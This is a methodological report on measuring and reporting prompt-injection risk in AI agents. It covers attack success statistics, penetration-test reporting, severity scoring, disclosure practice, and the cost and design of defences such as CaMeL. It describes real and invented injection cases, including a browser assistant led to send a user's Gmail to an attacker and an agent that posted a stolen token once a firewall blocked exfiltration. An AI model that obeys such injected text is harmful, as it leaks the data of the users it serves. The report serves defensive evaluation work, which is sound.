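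The choice can change which product looks safer. In the same browser test, attackers succeeded on 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and 40.0% against Opus 4.7, but they broke 76.0% of scenarios with Sonnet 4.6 and 78.3% with Opus 4.7. In coding, a vendor could truthfully describe Opus 4.8 as three times as vulnerable as Opus 4.7 or as marginally safer. The per-attempt rate was 7.03% for Opus 4.8 and 2.34% for Opus 4.7, but after 200 attempts, Shade had succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 24 of 40 against Opus 4.7.

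Some testers report a third figure, the success rate of their single best attack. CAISI's 81% was such a rate. The attack with the highest success rate in a test probably got it partly by luck, so testers should choose the attack on one set of scenarios and measure its success rate on another.

The phrase "one attempt" is ambiguous too. In its May card, Anthropic labels the 7.03% as the rate for one attempt, which a reader could take to mean the attacker's first try. In its July card, Anthropic describes the same 7.03% as the share of all attempts that succeeded, with 200 attempts at each scenario. An adaptive attacker learns from earlier attempts, so its first try may succeed less often than its average one. Vendors should state whether they are reporting the success rate for first tries or for all attempts.

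Testers also have to decide whether to count attacks that the agent never sees. Suppose they plant 1,000 injections, and the agent reads 400 of them and obeys 20. The attack success rate is 5% if they count only the injections it read, but 2% if they count all those planted. In the May browser test, Anthropic counted only injections that the model had viewed. This is fairer to a capable model that explores more pages, but a vendor that counted every planted injection would get a lower rate for the same behaviour. For Opus 5, Anthropic selected environments in which the agent always sees the attack, so both methods give the same rate.

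### When the attacker keeps trying

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the attacker fails every one of *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.5% and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%, so a rate that looks negligible for one email is serious if the attacker can send 100.

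Vendors and buyers should not apply the formula to an average rate, though, because scenarios differ. The table shows three invented agents, each tested on 100 scenarios. Against each agent, 1% of single attempts succeed.

| Where the weakness lies | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 1% chance of success | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Ten scenarios have a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | 7% | 10% |
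| One scenario always succeeds, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the first case, repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success in every scenario. In the last, an attacker who has failed once gains nothing by trying again in the same scenario, and the vendor can remove all the measured risk by fixing one weakness. Buyers can tell these agents apart by their attack success rates after 100 attempts, but not by their per-attempt rates.

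To get the correct figure, a tester would apply the formula to each scenario's success rate and then average the results. For a given average rate, the result is highest when every scenario is equally weak. Putting the average rate into the formula therefore overstates the danger from an attacker whose chances stay constant within each scenario. It can understate the danger from an attacker who learns, if that average was measured on first tries.

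Published attack success rates are well below the formula's predictions when the number of attempts is large. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which come from a Gray Swan benchmark. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from CAISI, and the rest come from Anthropic's system cards. Except for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the products had no added safeguards.

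| Product and test | Single-attempt rate | Attempts | Observed rate | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 62.8% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five injection tasks | 57% | 25 | 80% | Over 99.9% |
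| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 7.1% | 66% |

For Opus 4.6, the formula predicts a success in nearly every scenario within 20 attempts. But Anthropic reported 78.6% after 200 attempts per scenario, which corresponds to 11 of 14 scenarios, so every attempt failed in the other three. Successes were even more concentrated for Opus 5, where about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If those 15 successes had been spread evenly, the attacker could have succeeded in most of the 14 scenarios.

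The results for Opus 4.5 show why extrapolation is risky. The formula is only about five percentage points too high at ten attempts, so a tester who stopped there might have trusted it, but it is 36 points too high at 100 attempts.

The formula is also unreliable for estimating a single-attempt rate from a multi-attempt one. If a vendor published only the 20.0% attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol after 15 attempts, the formula would imply a single-attempt rate of 1.5%, about half the real one. Testers should run as many attempts as the claim covers and publish the success rate at several points along the way.

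Anyone reporting a success rate should also say whether the attacker repeated one attack or used a new one each time. CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, which mainly measures how much the agent's behaviour varies when the input stays the same. Trying 25 different attacks would also test how many kinds of attack the agent can resist. The model's settings also affect the results of repeated attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues made Llama 2's responses more random, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose, because many requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally.

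### When no attack succeeds

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the true rate is zero. An upper confidence bound is the highest true rate still compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence, usually 95%. If *n* independent trials produce no success, the bound is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 5%, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

When no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is approximately 3/*n*. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode in 129 browser scenarios, so the bound is 2.3%. If attackers could break 2.3% of such scenarios in ten attempts, a test of 129 would still find no successful attack one time in 20. The result is excellent, but 129 scenarios are too few to support a claim that attackers would break at most 1% of them. That claim takes 299 independent trials without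 a success, and "at most 0.1%" takes 2,995.

When some attacks succeed, testers can use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method. The table gives 95% upper bounds for several of Anthropic's results.

| Product and configuration | Scenarios broken | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, computer use, no safeguards | 1 of 14 | 7.1% | 30% |
| Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 0 of 40 | 0% | 7.2% |
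| Opus 5, browser, auto mode | 0 of 129 | 0% | 2.3% |
| Opus 4.8, browser, auto mode | 1 of 129 | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Opus 4.8, browser, safeguards at release, thinking on | 5 of 129 | 3.9% | 8.0% |

The coding result shows how easily a summary can leave out the unit. Anthropic allowed 200 attempts for each attack goal, but VentureBeat described the result as a "0% success rate across 200 attempts". If 200 were the total, the upper bound would be 1.5%. The total was probably 8,000, because the other models' rates after 200 attempts in the same table are all multiples of 2.5%, which fits the 40 scenarios that Anthropic reports in later cards. Treating all 8,000 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.04% on the success rate per attempt. Counting scenarios instead gives an upper bound of 7.2% on the share of scenarios that an attacker could break within 200 attempts, which is a different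 quantity.

All these bounds account only for chance variation in the results of the attacker used in the test. The attack success rate was 0% in Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, so Gray Swan supplied a stronger attacker. Against the same model, the new attacker succeeded on 28.0% of attempts and in 78.6% of scenarios after 200 attempts. If the original test also had 14 scenarios, its upper bound was 19%, which was correct for the old attacker but did not apply to the new one.

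Vendors can also get a run with no successful attacks by repeating the test. An agent with a true rate of 1% gets through 299 trials without a successful attack about 5% of the time. If the vendor runs that test 14 times, the chance of at least one such run is just over half. The vendor should fix the number of trials in advance and publish every run, including those from before the last round of fixes. Even an honest vendor needs a true rate well below 1% to pass reliably, since an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would get through 299 trials without a successful attack only 22% of the time. Allowing one successful attack raises the number of trials needed to claim "at most 1%" from 299 to 473.

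### What 6,000 failed emails show

In February 2026 the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and invited the public to make it reveal a file of secrets. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI assistants, and used Claude Opus 4.6 with about 15 lines of security instructions. It received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in the first three days (Irarrázaval, 2026, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*). As of June, there had been about 6,000 attempts, and nobody had obtained the secrets (Willison, 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*).

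Treating the 6,000 emails as independent trials gives an upper bound of 0.05%. But one person's emails tend to resemble each other, and counting each of the 2,000 people as one trial triples the bound to 0.15%. Neither figure is a sound estimate of the risk from a serious attacker, because the volunteers were not a random sample of the people who might attack a real company.

Suppose one person in 1,000 has a method that works half the time. About two of the 2,000 volunteers would have it, and there is a one-in-four chance that both would fail. The challenge could therefore end without a leak, even though a company attacked by one of those people would face a 50% risk of one.

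The rules probably kept some skilled attackers away. hackmyclaw (2026), the challenge's website, offered $1,000 only to the first person to extract the secrets. It also banned automated mass-sending. The agent normally didn't reply, so participants got little feedback. Irarrázaval noted that most attempts were one-shot and thought a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once.

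The emails also influenced each other. After a few hundred, the agent began skipping messages that looked like injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. The agent was therefore expecting attacks when later emails arrived, and it did not fully process some of them. An ordinary company's agent would not usually receive 500 suspicious emails before the first serious attempt.

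The challenge is still evidence that simple email attacks on Opus 4.6 rarely work, at least when the model has clear instructions. But it tested only one scenario with one goal, and the same model failed in 11 of 14 scenarios when Shade attacked it on a graphical system. Willison thought that developers' training against injections was having an effect, but still advised against using an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

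### Why ten attempts count for less than ten trials

Attempts at the same scenario share a user task, a web page and an attacker's goal, so they tend to succeed or fail together. This tendency, which statisticians call clustering, makes an attack success rate less precise than it would be if the same number of attempts were independent.

Survey researchers correct for clustering by dividing the number of attempts by a *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between them. For Anthropic's browser results for Opus 4.8, *ρ* can be roughly estimated with the beta-binomial, a standard model for clustered results, which reproduces both the 31.5% of attempts and the 62.8% of scenarios if *ρ* is about 0.5. With ten attempts per scenario, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,290 attempts are equivalent to about 235 independent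 ones. The 95% margin of error on the 31.5% is then about 6 percentage points either way, compared with 2.5 if all the attempts were independent.

Extra attempts at the same scenarios would have added little precision. With *ρ* at 0.5, even an unlimited number of attempts at each of 129 scenarios would give only as much precision as 258 independent attempts. A tester who can make 1,290 attempts would get the most precise per-attempt rate by trying 1,290 different scenarios once each. But that design could not show what happens when the attacker keeps trying, so a good test needs many scenarios and several attempts at each.

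A tester with the full results can estimate the uncertainty without estimating *ρ*. The tester can draw 129 scenarios at random from the original 129, allowing repeats, keep all the attempts in each one, and recalculate the attack success rate. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much the rate depends on which scenarios were in the test. The method fails if no attempts succeeded, because every draw then gives zero. If every scenario gets the same number of attempts, the tester can instead use the per-scenario bound as a cautious bound for the per-attempt rate, because the share of successful attempts can't exceed the share of broken scenarios.

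When counts are small, random variation can look like a real change. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 0.26% of browser scenarios with Anthropic's previous safeguards and in 0.77% with the updated ones. The rate tripled, but only from one scenario to three out of 389. If the two sets of safeguards were equally good, four successes would still split at least as unevenly as three to one 10 times out of 16.

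Comparisons are more precise when both products face the same scenarios and the tester publishes the result of each one. Suppose attackers break product A in 20 of 40 scenarios and product B in 12. From those totals alone, a buyer can't be confident that B is safer. But if attackers break both products in 11 of the scenarios, they break only A in nine and only B in one. Two equally secure products would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

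### When the judge makes mistakes

Every rate depends on a judge, and a judge can flag a failed attack as a success or miss a real one. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the expected effect on a per-attempt rate:

reported rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*).

Here *α* is the true rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it wrongly flags.

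Suppose the true rate is 50%, and the judge catches 95% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures. The reported rate will be 48%, which is close enough for most purposes. But for a secure agent with a true rate of 0.5%, the same judge will give a reported rate of 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 99.5% = 1.47%, almost three times too high. In 20,000 attempts, the judge would catch 95 of the 100 real successes and wrongly flag 199 failures.

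Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. This judge correctly labels 99% of failed attacks, but if its mistakes are independent, after 200 attempts per scenario it will flag at least one success in 87% of completely secure scenarios. A per-scenario success rate can therefore mostly reflect the judge's errors.

In principle, a tester can reverse the formula: *α* = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). At low rates, the answer depends too heavily on the exact FPR. With a reported rate of 1.47%, an FPR of 0.5% would put the true rate at 1.0%, while an FPR of 1.5% would put it slightly below zero. It is safer for people to check every success the judge flags. In the example, they would read 294 transcripts instead of 20,000 and remove all the false alarms. They would still miss the five real successes the judge overlooked, so testers should also measure how many known successes the judge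 catches.

A judge's errors can make one product look more secure than another when both are equally secure. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed attacks on the first system as successes, the reported rate will be 46%. If it counts 90% and 30% on the second, the reported rate will be 60%, which is 14 points higher.

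They also cite real cases, including a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT reversed the ranking, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. They recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each product and attack method. A program that checks whether money has moved should make fewer mistakes than a model that reads transcripts, but it can still miss a kind of successful attack that its programmer did not expect.

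### The numbers to report

A claim needs seven entries for each surface and configuration. The example describes an invented browser agent.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Size of the test, fixed in advance | 300 scenarios, 10 attempts at each |
| Attempts in which the agent read the attack | 3,000 of 3,000 |
| Successful attempts | 12 of 3,000 (0.4%) |
| Scenarios with a success on the first attempt | 1 of 300 (0.3%) |
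| Scenarios with at least one success in 10 attempts | 4 of 300 (1.3%) |
| 95% upper bound on the 10-attempt rate | 3.0% |
| Judge and its errors | A program; it caught 57 of 60 known successes; people rejected 3 of the 15 it flagged |

A vendor that wants to advertise one number should use the upper bound and state the number of attempts: "at most 3.0% of scenarios within 10 attempts, at 95% confidence". This gives vendors a reason to run larger tests, because a small test with no successful attacks still has a high upper bound. Advertising the observed rate would encourage smaller tests, because testing fewer scenarios makes a result of zero more likely.

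Alongside the table, the vendor should publish a file with one row per attempt, giving the scenario, the attempt's position in the sequence, whether the agent read the attack, and the verdicts of the judge and any human checker. The file can leave out the text of the attacks. A buyer who prefers a different rate could calculate it from this file without asking the vendor to repeat the test. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the existing logs were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates.

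## Describing the successful attacks, their harm and the cost of the defences

A buyer who knows how often attacks on an agent succeed still needs to know what the attackers gained and how much useful work the defences hindered. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into systems, have long experience assessing what attackers gain. They write a report on each way in.

### What a penetration-test report contains

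Three documents cover most of what belongs in such a report. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) wrote NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* for organisations that plan and run security tests. Practitioners wrote the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which includes the chapter *Reporting*. PCI SSC, the council that sets security rules for companies handling payment cards, published *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015).

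| Part | What the testers record | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and exclusions | The systems they could attack, and those the owner put off limits, such as a payroll database | Flaws in an excluded system will not appear in the report |
| Rules of engagement | Permitted and forbidden actions, working hours, whom to call if something breaks | Real attackers do not accept these limits |
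| Dates and effort | When they tested and for how long | Ten weeks of work usually finds more than one |
| Method | Tools, manual work and any problems, such as a firewall that blocked their traffic | A short list of findings can come from a poor test |
| Findings | Each weakness, with evidence, the systems affected and a severity rating | The owner has to decide what to fix first |
| Retest | Which fixes they checked, when, and the result | A fix may not work |

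Some of the advice behind these headings applies directly to agents. PCI SSC recommends that a company stop its intrusion-prevention system from interfering with the test, to learn how well the services behind it would resist attack if it failed. Anthropic's tests of models without safeguards provide the same kind of information. PTES also calls for figures on how well the protections worked, such as how many attacks the intrusion-prevention system blocked, so a full report covers results with and without the protections.

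NIST warns that administrators sometimes tighten their settings before a test and loosen them afterwards. An agent vendor could do this by switching on extra confirmation prompts for the testers.

*Obsidian Sync Security Assessment* (Doyle and Ilunga, 2025) is an example of a finished assessment report. Doyle and Ilunga reviewed the code of a service that backs up encrypted notes, and named the exact version they reviewed. In five days, with two engineer-weeks of work, they found 11 problems, five of them of high severity. They also listed three areas they had not fully examined. When they later checked the fixes, Obsidian had resolved five problems completely and three partly. The other three remained, including one of high severity.

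### What the report does not claim

Penetration testers do not claim to have found every flaw. Doyle and Ilunga's report includes a notice that readers should not treat its findings as a comprehensive list. Testers run out of time, and sometimes they agree with the client to stop early. In one PCI SSC case study, the client and testers agreed that no more testing was necessary once the testers had extracted data from a database or taken control of a web server. PCI SSC also warns that finding a flaw in one part of an application may not reveal the same flaw elsewhere.

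Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a test of Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, that Perplexity commissioned before launch. The testers found four prompt injection techniques and used them to make Comet's assistant send a user's Gmail messages to an attacker when the user asked for a summary of a web page. Perplexity's security lead said the work had helped close these gaps before launch. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that in October 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave published another attack on Comet, which hid instructions in a screenshot as faint blue text on yellow. This attack does not make Trail of Bits' report wrong, because the report covered only what the testers had found.

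Customers seldom see the full penetration test report. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* covers the scope of its last three tests but none of the findings. Many vendors hand out a letter of attestation, which the testing firm writes for outsiders. According to Packetlabs, a testing firm, the letter often includes the dates, scope, method and a high-level summary of the findings.

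Readers can easily mistake a letter like this for a guarantee. In its sample *Security Attestation Letter* (2020) for an invented company, Secure Ideas rates the application's controls as "above the standards" for such software, then declines in the next paragraph to guarantee that the application is safe from all risks. A salesperson can quote the praise and leave out the disclaimer. Qualysec's *Letter Of Attestation* describes its letter as verifying that an application "now complies with industry standards", which is more than a penetration test can establish. Intigriti's *Hybrid letter of attestation example* is more informative because it gives the dates, the hours of effort (40) and the number of vulnerabilities (12).

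In 2005, a tester asked a mailing list for a standard format for such letters because customers often demanded proof. Van de Wiele (2005) called certificates for resisting a test "very dangerous", since nothing can guarantee that the testers found every flaw. Sierchio (2005) replied that it depends on what the certificate attests to and how people interpret it, and saw no harm in confirming acceptable resistance to known vulnerabilities on a certain date. Similarly, a tester of agents can defend the claim "This version resisted this attacker, with this budget, in March", but not the claim "secure against prompt injection".

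### The harm behind an average

Attackers succeeded 57% of the time on average across CAISI's five injection tasks, but the tasks differ greatly in harm. In the mildest, the agent sends a stranger an innocuous email. In the worst, it emails the five largest files in the user's cloud drive to the attacker, deletes the originals and sends the user a ransom demand. CAISI found that the attack that ran a malicious program succeeded often, and it is among the most harmful because it can lead to many further attacks. Mass data theft had a low success rate, but CAISI argued that its consequences were too serious to ignore.

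Two invented agents show what the average can hide. The last column gives one buyer's estimate of the loss from each successful attack.

| Attacker's goal | Agent A | Agent B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a harmless email | 100% | 10% | $0 |
| Run a malicious program | 20% | 90% | $50,000 |
| Obtain a login code | 65% | 65% | $5,000 |
| Send phishing emails to the user's contacts | 90% | 20% | $10,000 |
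| Steal and delete files, then demand a ransom | 10% | 100% | $200,000 |
| **Average success rate** | **57%** | **57%** | |

If an attacker tries each goal once, the expected loss is $42,250 with agent A and $250,250 with agent B. Under PTES, testers should work out losses with their client, but an agent vendor with thousands of customers can't do this for each one. It can instead publish the success rate for each goal and let buyers fill in their own losses. The calculation assumes that attackers try every goal equally often. Attackers will prefer the profitable goals, so buyers should look most closely at the rows for the most damaging ones.

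Vendors should give these rates for repeated attempts as well, because the rates for CAISI's individual tasks changed significantly over 25 attempts.

A failed attack can also come close to causing harm. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, measured how many of the steps towards the attacker's goal an agent completed. In one AgentDojo scenario, an injected message told the agent to copy every Slack message to an outside website. The agent completed five of the six steps, listing the channels and reading them, but never posted the messages. But the user had asked it to find the channel with the fewest messages, which would require much the same steps. A vendor that reports near misses should therefore not count steps that the user's own task required.

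### Can one severity score serve?

Testers usually rank findings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much that would harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. PCI SSC advises testers to document how they reached each rating and explain any change to a standard score.

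CVSS fits agents poorly. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their inbox, and a malicious email makes it send their private files to a stranger. CVSS 3.1, an older version still in wide use, rates this flaw 7.5 ("high") if the attack needs no special access, difficult conditions or action by the user. If the user has to do something, the score drops to 6.5 ("medium"). Two careful scorers could disagree about whether asking for the summary counts as such an action, because the user would have asked for it anyway.

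CVSS also has no field for an attack success rate. The closest field is attack complexity, which can only be low or high. Choosing "high" would lower the score from 7.5 to 5.9, but it would not distinguish an attack that works 30% of the time from one that works 0.5% of the time.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for agents. In March, Huang (2026) announced the current draft in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The system starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and accounts for ten factors that can increase the harm an agent does. According to the security company Spektion, the final score also reflects a threat multiplier and a factor for mitigations.

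OWASP's document includes a caveat about treating ordinal scales as interval scales, a problem in many scoring systems. Suppose a tester gives an agent 0, 1 or 2 points each for how independently it acts and how much it remembers. Two points mean more risk than one, but nobody knows whether they mean twice as much. Adding the points treats every step as the same size, so two agents that both total 3 may have very different risks.

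Some testers rate harm and difficulty of exploitation separately. Trail of Bits' *Every part of the report does a job* argues that a moderately harmful flaw that is easy to exploit can matter more than a critical one that is hard to reach. The company is advertising its own report format, but the Obsidian review supports the point. Doyle and Ilunga rated one finding, about secrets leaking through the time a comparison takes, as high in severity but also high in difficulty, because they had found no direct way to exploit it. A single score would have overstated the danger or understated the harm.

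A single score helps a security team rank hundreds of findings, and a contract can require the vendor to fix everything above a certain score within 30 days. A single score is less useful to a buyer comparing agents, so the harm, the attack success rate and the attacker's effort should appear separately, with any combined score beside them.

### How much of an attack to publish

Some security researchers complain that published attacks on agents are often incomplete and that nobody has run them from start to finish. Many of these attacks target agents that review code or sort bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. To do damage, an attacker has to trigger the agent, get text in front of it and deceive it, and the agent must have enough access to cause harm. A test that covers only the deception can make the danger look greater than it is. For example, one attack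 leaked a private repository (a project's store of code) only because its owner had given the agent read access across the whole organisation, while GitHub's default limits access to one repository.

Incomplete tests can also miss real attacks. In another GitHub case, an attacker looking for a secret access token did not find it in the first place they checked. They then found an encoded copy in a settings file, but a firewall blocked an attempt to send it out, so they had the agent post the token as a comment on GitHub itself. A simulation without that file or the firewall would have given a misleading result.

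A useful account of an attack includes the tested configuration, the threat model, the exact attack text and what happened. It also covers the attempts that failed and what stopped them. Buyers need these accounts to understand the harm. But a detailed account of one attack doesn't show how often others succeed, so buyers also need success rates from benchmarks to compare products. Some critics would nonetheless replace benchmarks with such accounts.

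A summary of an attack can omit details that determine whether it works. One of Trail of Bits' attacks on Comet used a fake system warning with three accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected the spelling, the agent identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Someone who knew only that the attack used "a fake system warning" might have written one with correct spelling and concluded that Comet was safe.

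There are still good reasons to withhold attack texts. NIST warns that test data would show an adversary how to exploit the systems, and recommends encrypting it and restricting access. An attack on an agent is even easier to reuse, because anyone can copy and paste it. It may also work on other companies' products, as many of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition did. Publishing it after one vendor has a fix could therefore still harm competitors' customers.

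Testers already compromise by withholding some details or delaying publication. Obsidian's published report has the vulnerable code blacked out but keeps the severity ratings, explanations and retest results. Trail of Bits attacked Comet in April 2025 and published the attack texts in February 2026. Brave gave Perplexity notice on 2 October 2025 and published on 21 October. A longer delay gives the vendor more time for repairs but leaves customers unaware of the problem for longer.

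A vendor could also give the full attack texts to an outside evaluator in confidence. The evaluator would rerun the attacks and report the harm, the number of successes and whether the vendor's account was accurate. The vendor could publish a hash of the file on the same day, so that anyone could later check that the vendor had not swapped the attacks for weaker ones. The release date for the texts needs to be fixed in advance, or the vendor could keep them secret indefinitely. It should also leave time to warn other vendors whose products are vulnerable to the attacks.

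After the vendor has made repairs, the testers should retest with new variants of the attack as well as the original text, because with an agent, blocking one sentence is easy and proves little if a reworded version still works. The current payment-card rules require repeat testing to verify corrections, according to Blaze Information Security.

### What the defences cost the user

Because an agent that refuses every request would get a perfect security score, a security figure needs three figures for usefulness beside it, each with and without the safeguards:

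- *Task success without attack* is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.
- *Task success under attack* is the share of attacked scenarios in which the agent completes the user's task and the attacker fails.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of attack-free tasks in which a safeguard wrongly blocks something or interrupts the user with a warning.

The unit matters as much for false alarms as for attacks. If a detector wrongly flags only 1% of web pages and an agent reads 50 pages for a task, about 40% of tasks will have at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Real attacks are rare. If one page in 10,000 contains an injection, the same detector will raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack, and users may learn to dismiss its warnings.

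Zhu and Yang's study shows how a usefulness figure can change the choice of defence. They used their own automated attacker, TrajRed, to test defences in AgentDojo for an agent running on the small open model Qwen3-4B.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Task success without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 54.0% |
| Repeating the user's request to the agent | 31.9% | 42.8% |
| Injection detector | 6.4% | 27.8% |
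| TrajGuard | 0.0% | 52.7% |

The detector stopped most attacks, but with it running the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. TrajGuard, the researchers' own defence, reduced the agent's usefulness very little. It uses a language model to check the content the agent receives and the actions it proposes, and compares both with patterns from earlier attacks.

Zhu and Yang measured usefulness only without attacks. They did not report false alarms separately, but the table allows a rough estimate for the detector. If its interruptions caused the whole drop in the success rate from 54.0% to 27.8%, it must have interrupted at least a quarter of the attack-free tasks. It may have interrupted more, because a false alarm on a task that the agent would have failed anyway does not lower the success rate.

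TrajGuard could look considerably worse if it were measured by task success under attack. When it blocks something, it ends the agent's run, which also stops the user's task. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt a company's work could send emails designed to trigger the block. A defence that removed the malicious text and let the agent continue might have the same attack success rate and be much more useful.

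TrajGuard's zero attack success rate comes from a test on 141 pairs of user tasks and attacker's goals, so the upper confidence bound is about 2% if the pairs are independent. Zhu and Yang also did not retrain TrajRed to get past TrajGuard, so the result does not cover an attacker who adapts to the defence.

Even the usefulness figure depends on what the testers count. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhu and Yang give a task success rate of 30.8% for what appears to be the same undefended agent, perhaps because they averaged over a different set of tasks. A vendor should therefore measure usefulness with and without the defence on the same tasks, and list those tasks.

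The same paper includes an extreme case of a weak model that looks safe. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time against an agent using the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, but that agent completed only 10.2% of ordinary tasks.

Defences also take time and money. TrajGuard runs its checks throughout the task on a model with about 9 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model inside the agent it protects. A vendor should report the added delay and computing cost per task, since a customer who finds a safeguard too slow or expensive may switch it off.

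## Stating what an agent cannot do even when it is tricked

A design guarantee is a claim that the way a system works makes some action impossible, whatever an attacker tricks the model into trying. An example is "Nothing in an incoming email can make this agent send a file outside the company." If an email causes even one file to be sent out, the claim is false. A later test can cast doubt on a published attack success rate but cannot prove it false, because the later attackers may have been better.

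ChatGPT runs code in an environment that should have no connection to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how a single malicious prompt could still leak a user's messages and uploaded files through DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack hid data inside the lookups. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and there is no evidence that criminals had used it. This one working route was enough to show that the environment was not isolated, however many earlier attacks had failed.

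### How CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the plan

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a small task in which the agent must read a chat channel, find Bob's email address there and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm".

1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing from outside. It writes a short program with three steps: read the channel, extract the address, send the message.
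2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model does not see what the tools return.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns a value, here an email address, and the interpreter stores it.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the value inherits the record.
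5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its inputs and their records, and then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose an attacker posts "forward every file to this address" in the channel. The planning model never reads the post, so the post can't add a step to the program. The attacker can still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the policy is meant for that case. A policy that refuses recipients taken from untrusted text would block the message, but it would also block the message when the address really is Bob's.

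CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they cannot easily express a rule such as "every incident ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program that can reject a bad plan before any tool runs. The check is conservative, so it may also reject some safe plans.

### What the separation costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The last column excludes the attacked runs that did not finish.

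| Policies | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The policies nearly halved the number of tasks completed, and even without them only five of 622 attacks succeeded. Fixing the program in advance had already stopped most of the attacks, because in about two-thirds of the test cases the attack needed a tool call or file that the program for the user's task would never include. A buyer could reasonably switch the policies off, but would then have only a low attack success rate in testing, with no guarantee about where the data goes.

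Two of the five successful attacks came from a task in which the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The program therefore gave the attacker control, even though it was fixed before the agent read the file, as the design requires.

Banking is hard for CaMeL because the agent's next step often depends on what it has just read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports this dependence in 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks, but only 10% of its travel tasks and 5% of its workspace tasks. The fall to 37.5% is therefore probably steeper than a buyer would see with routine office work.

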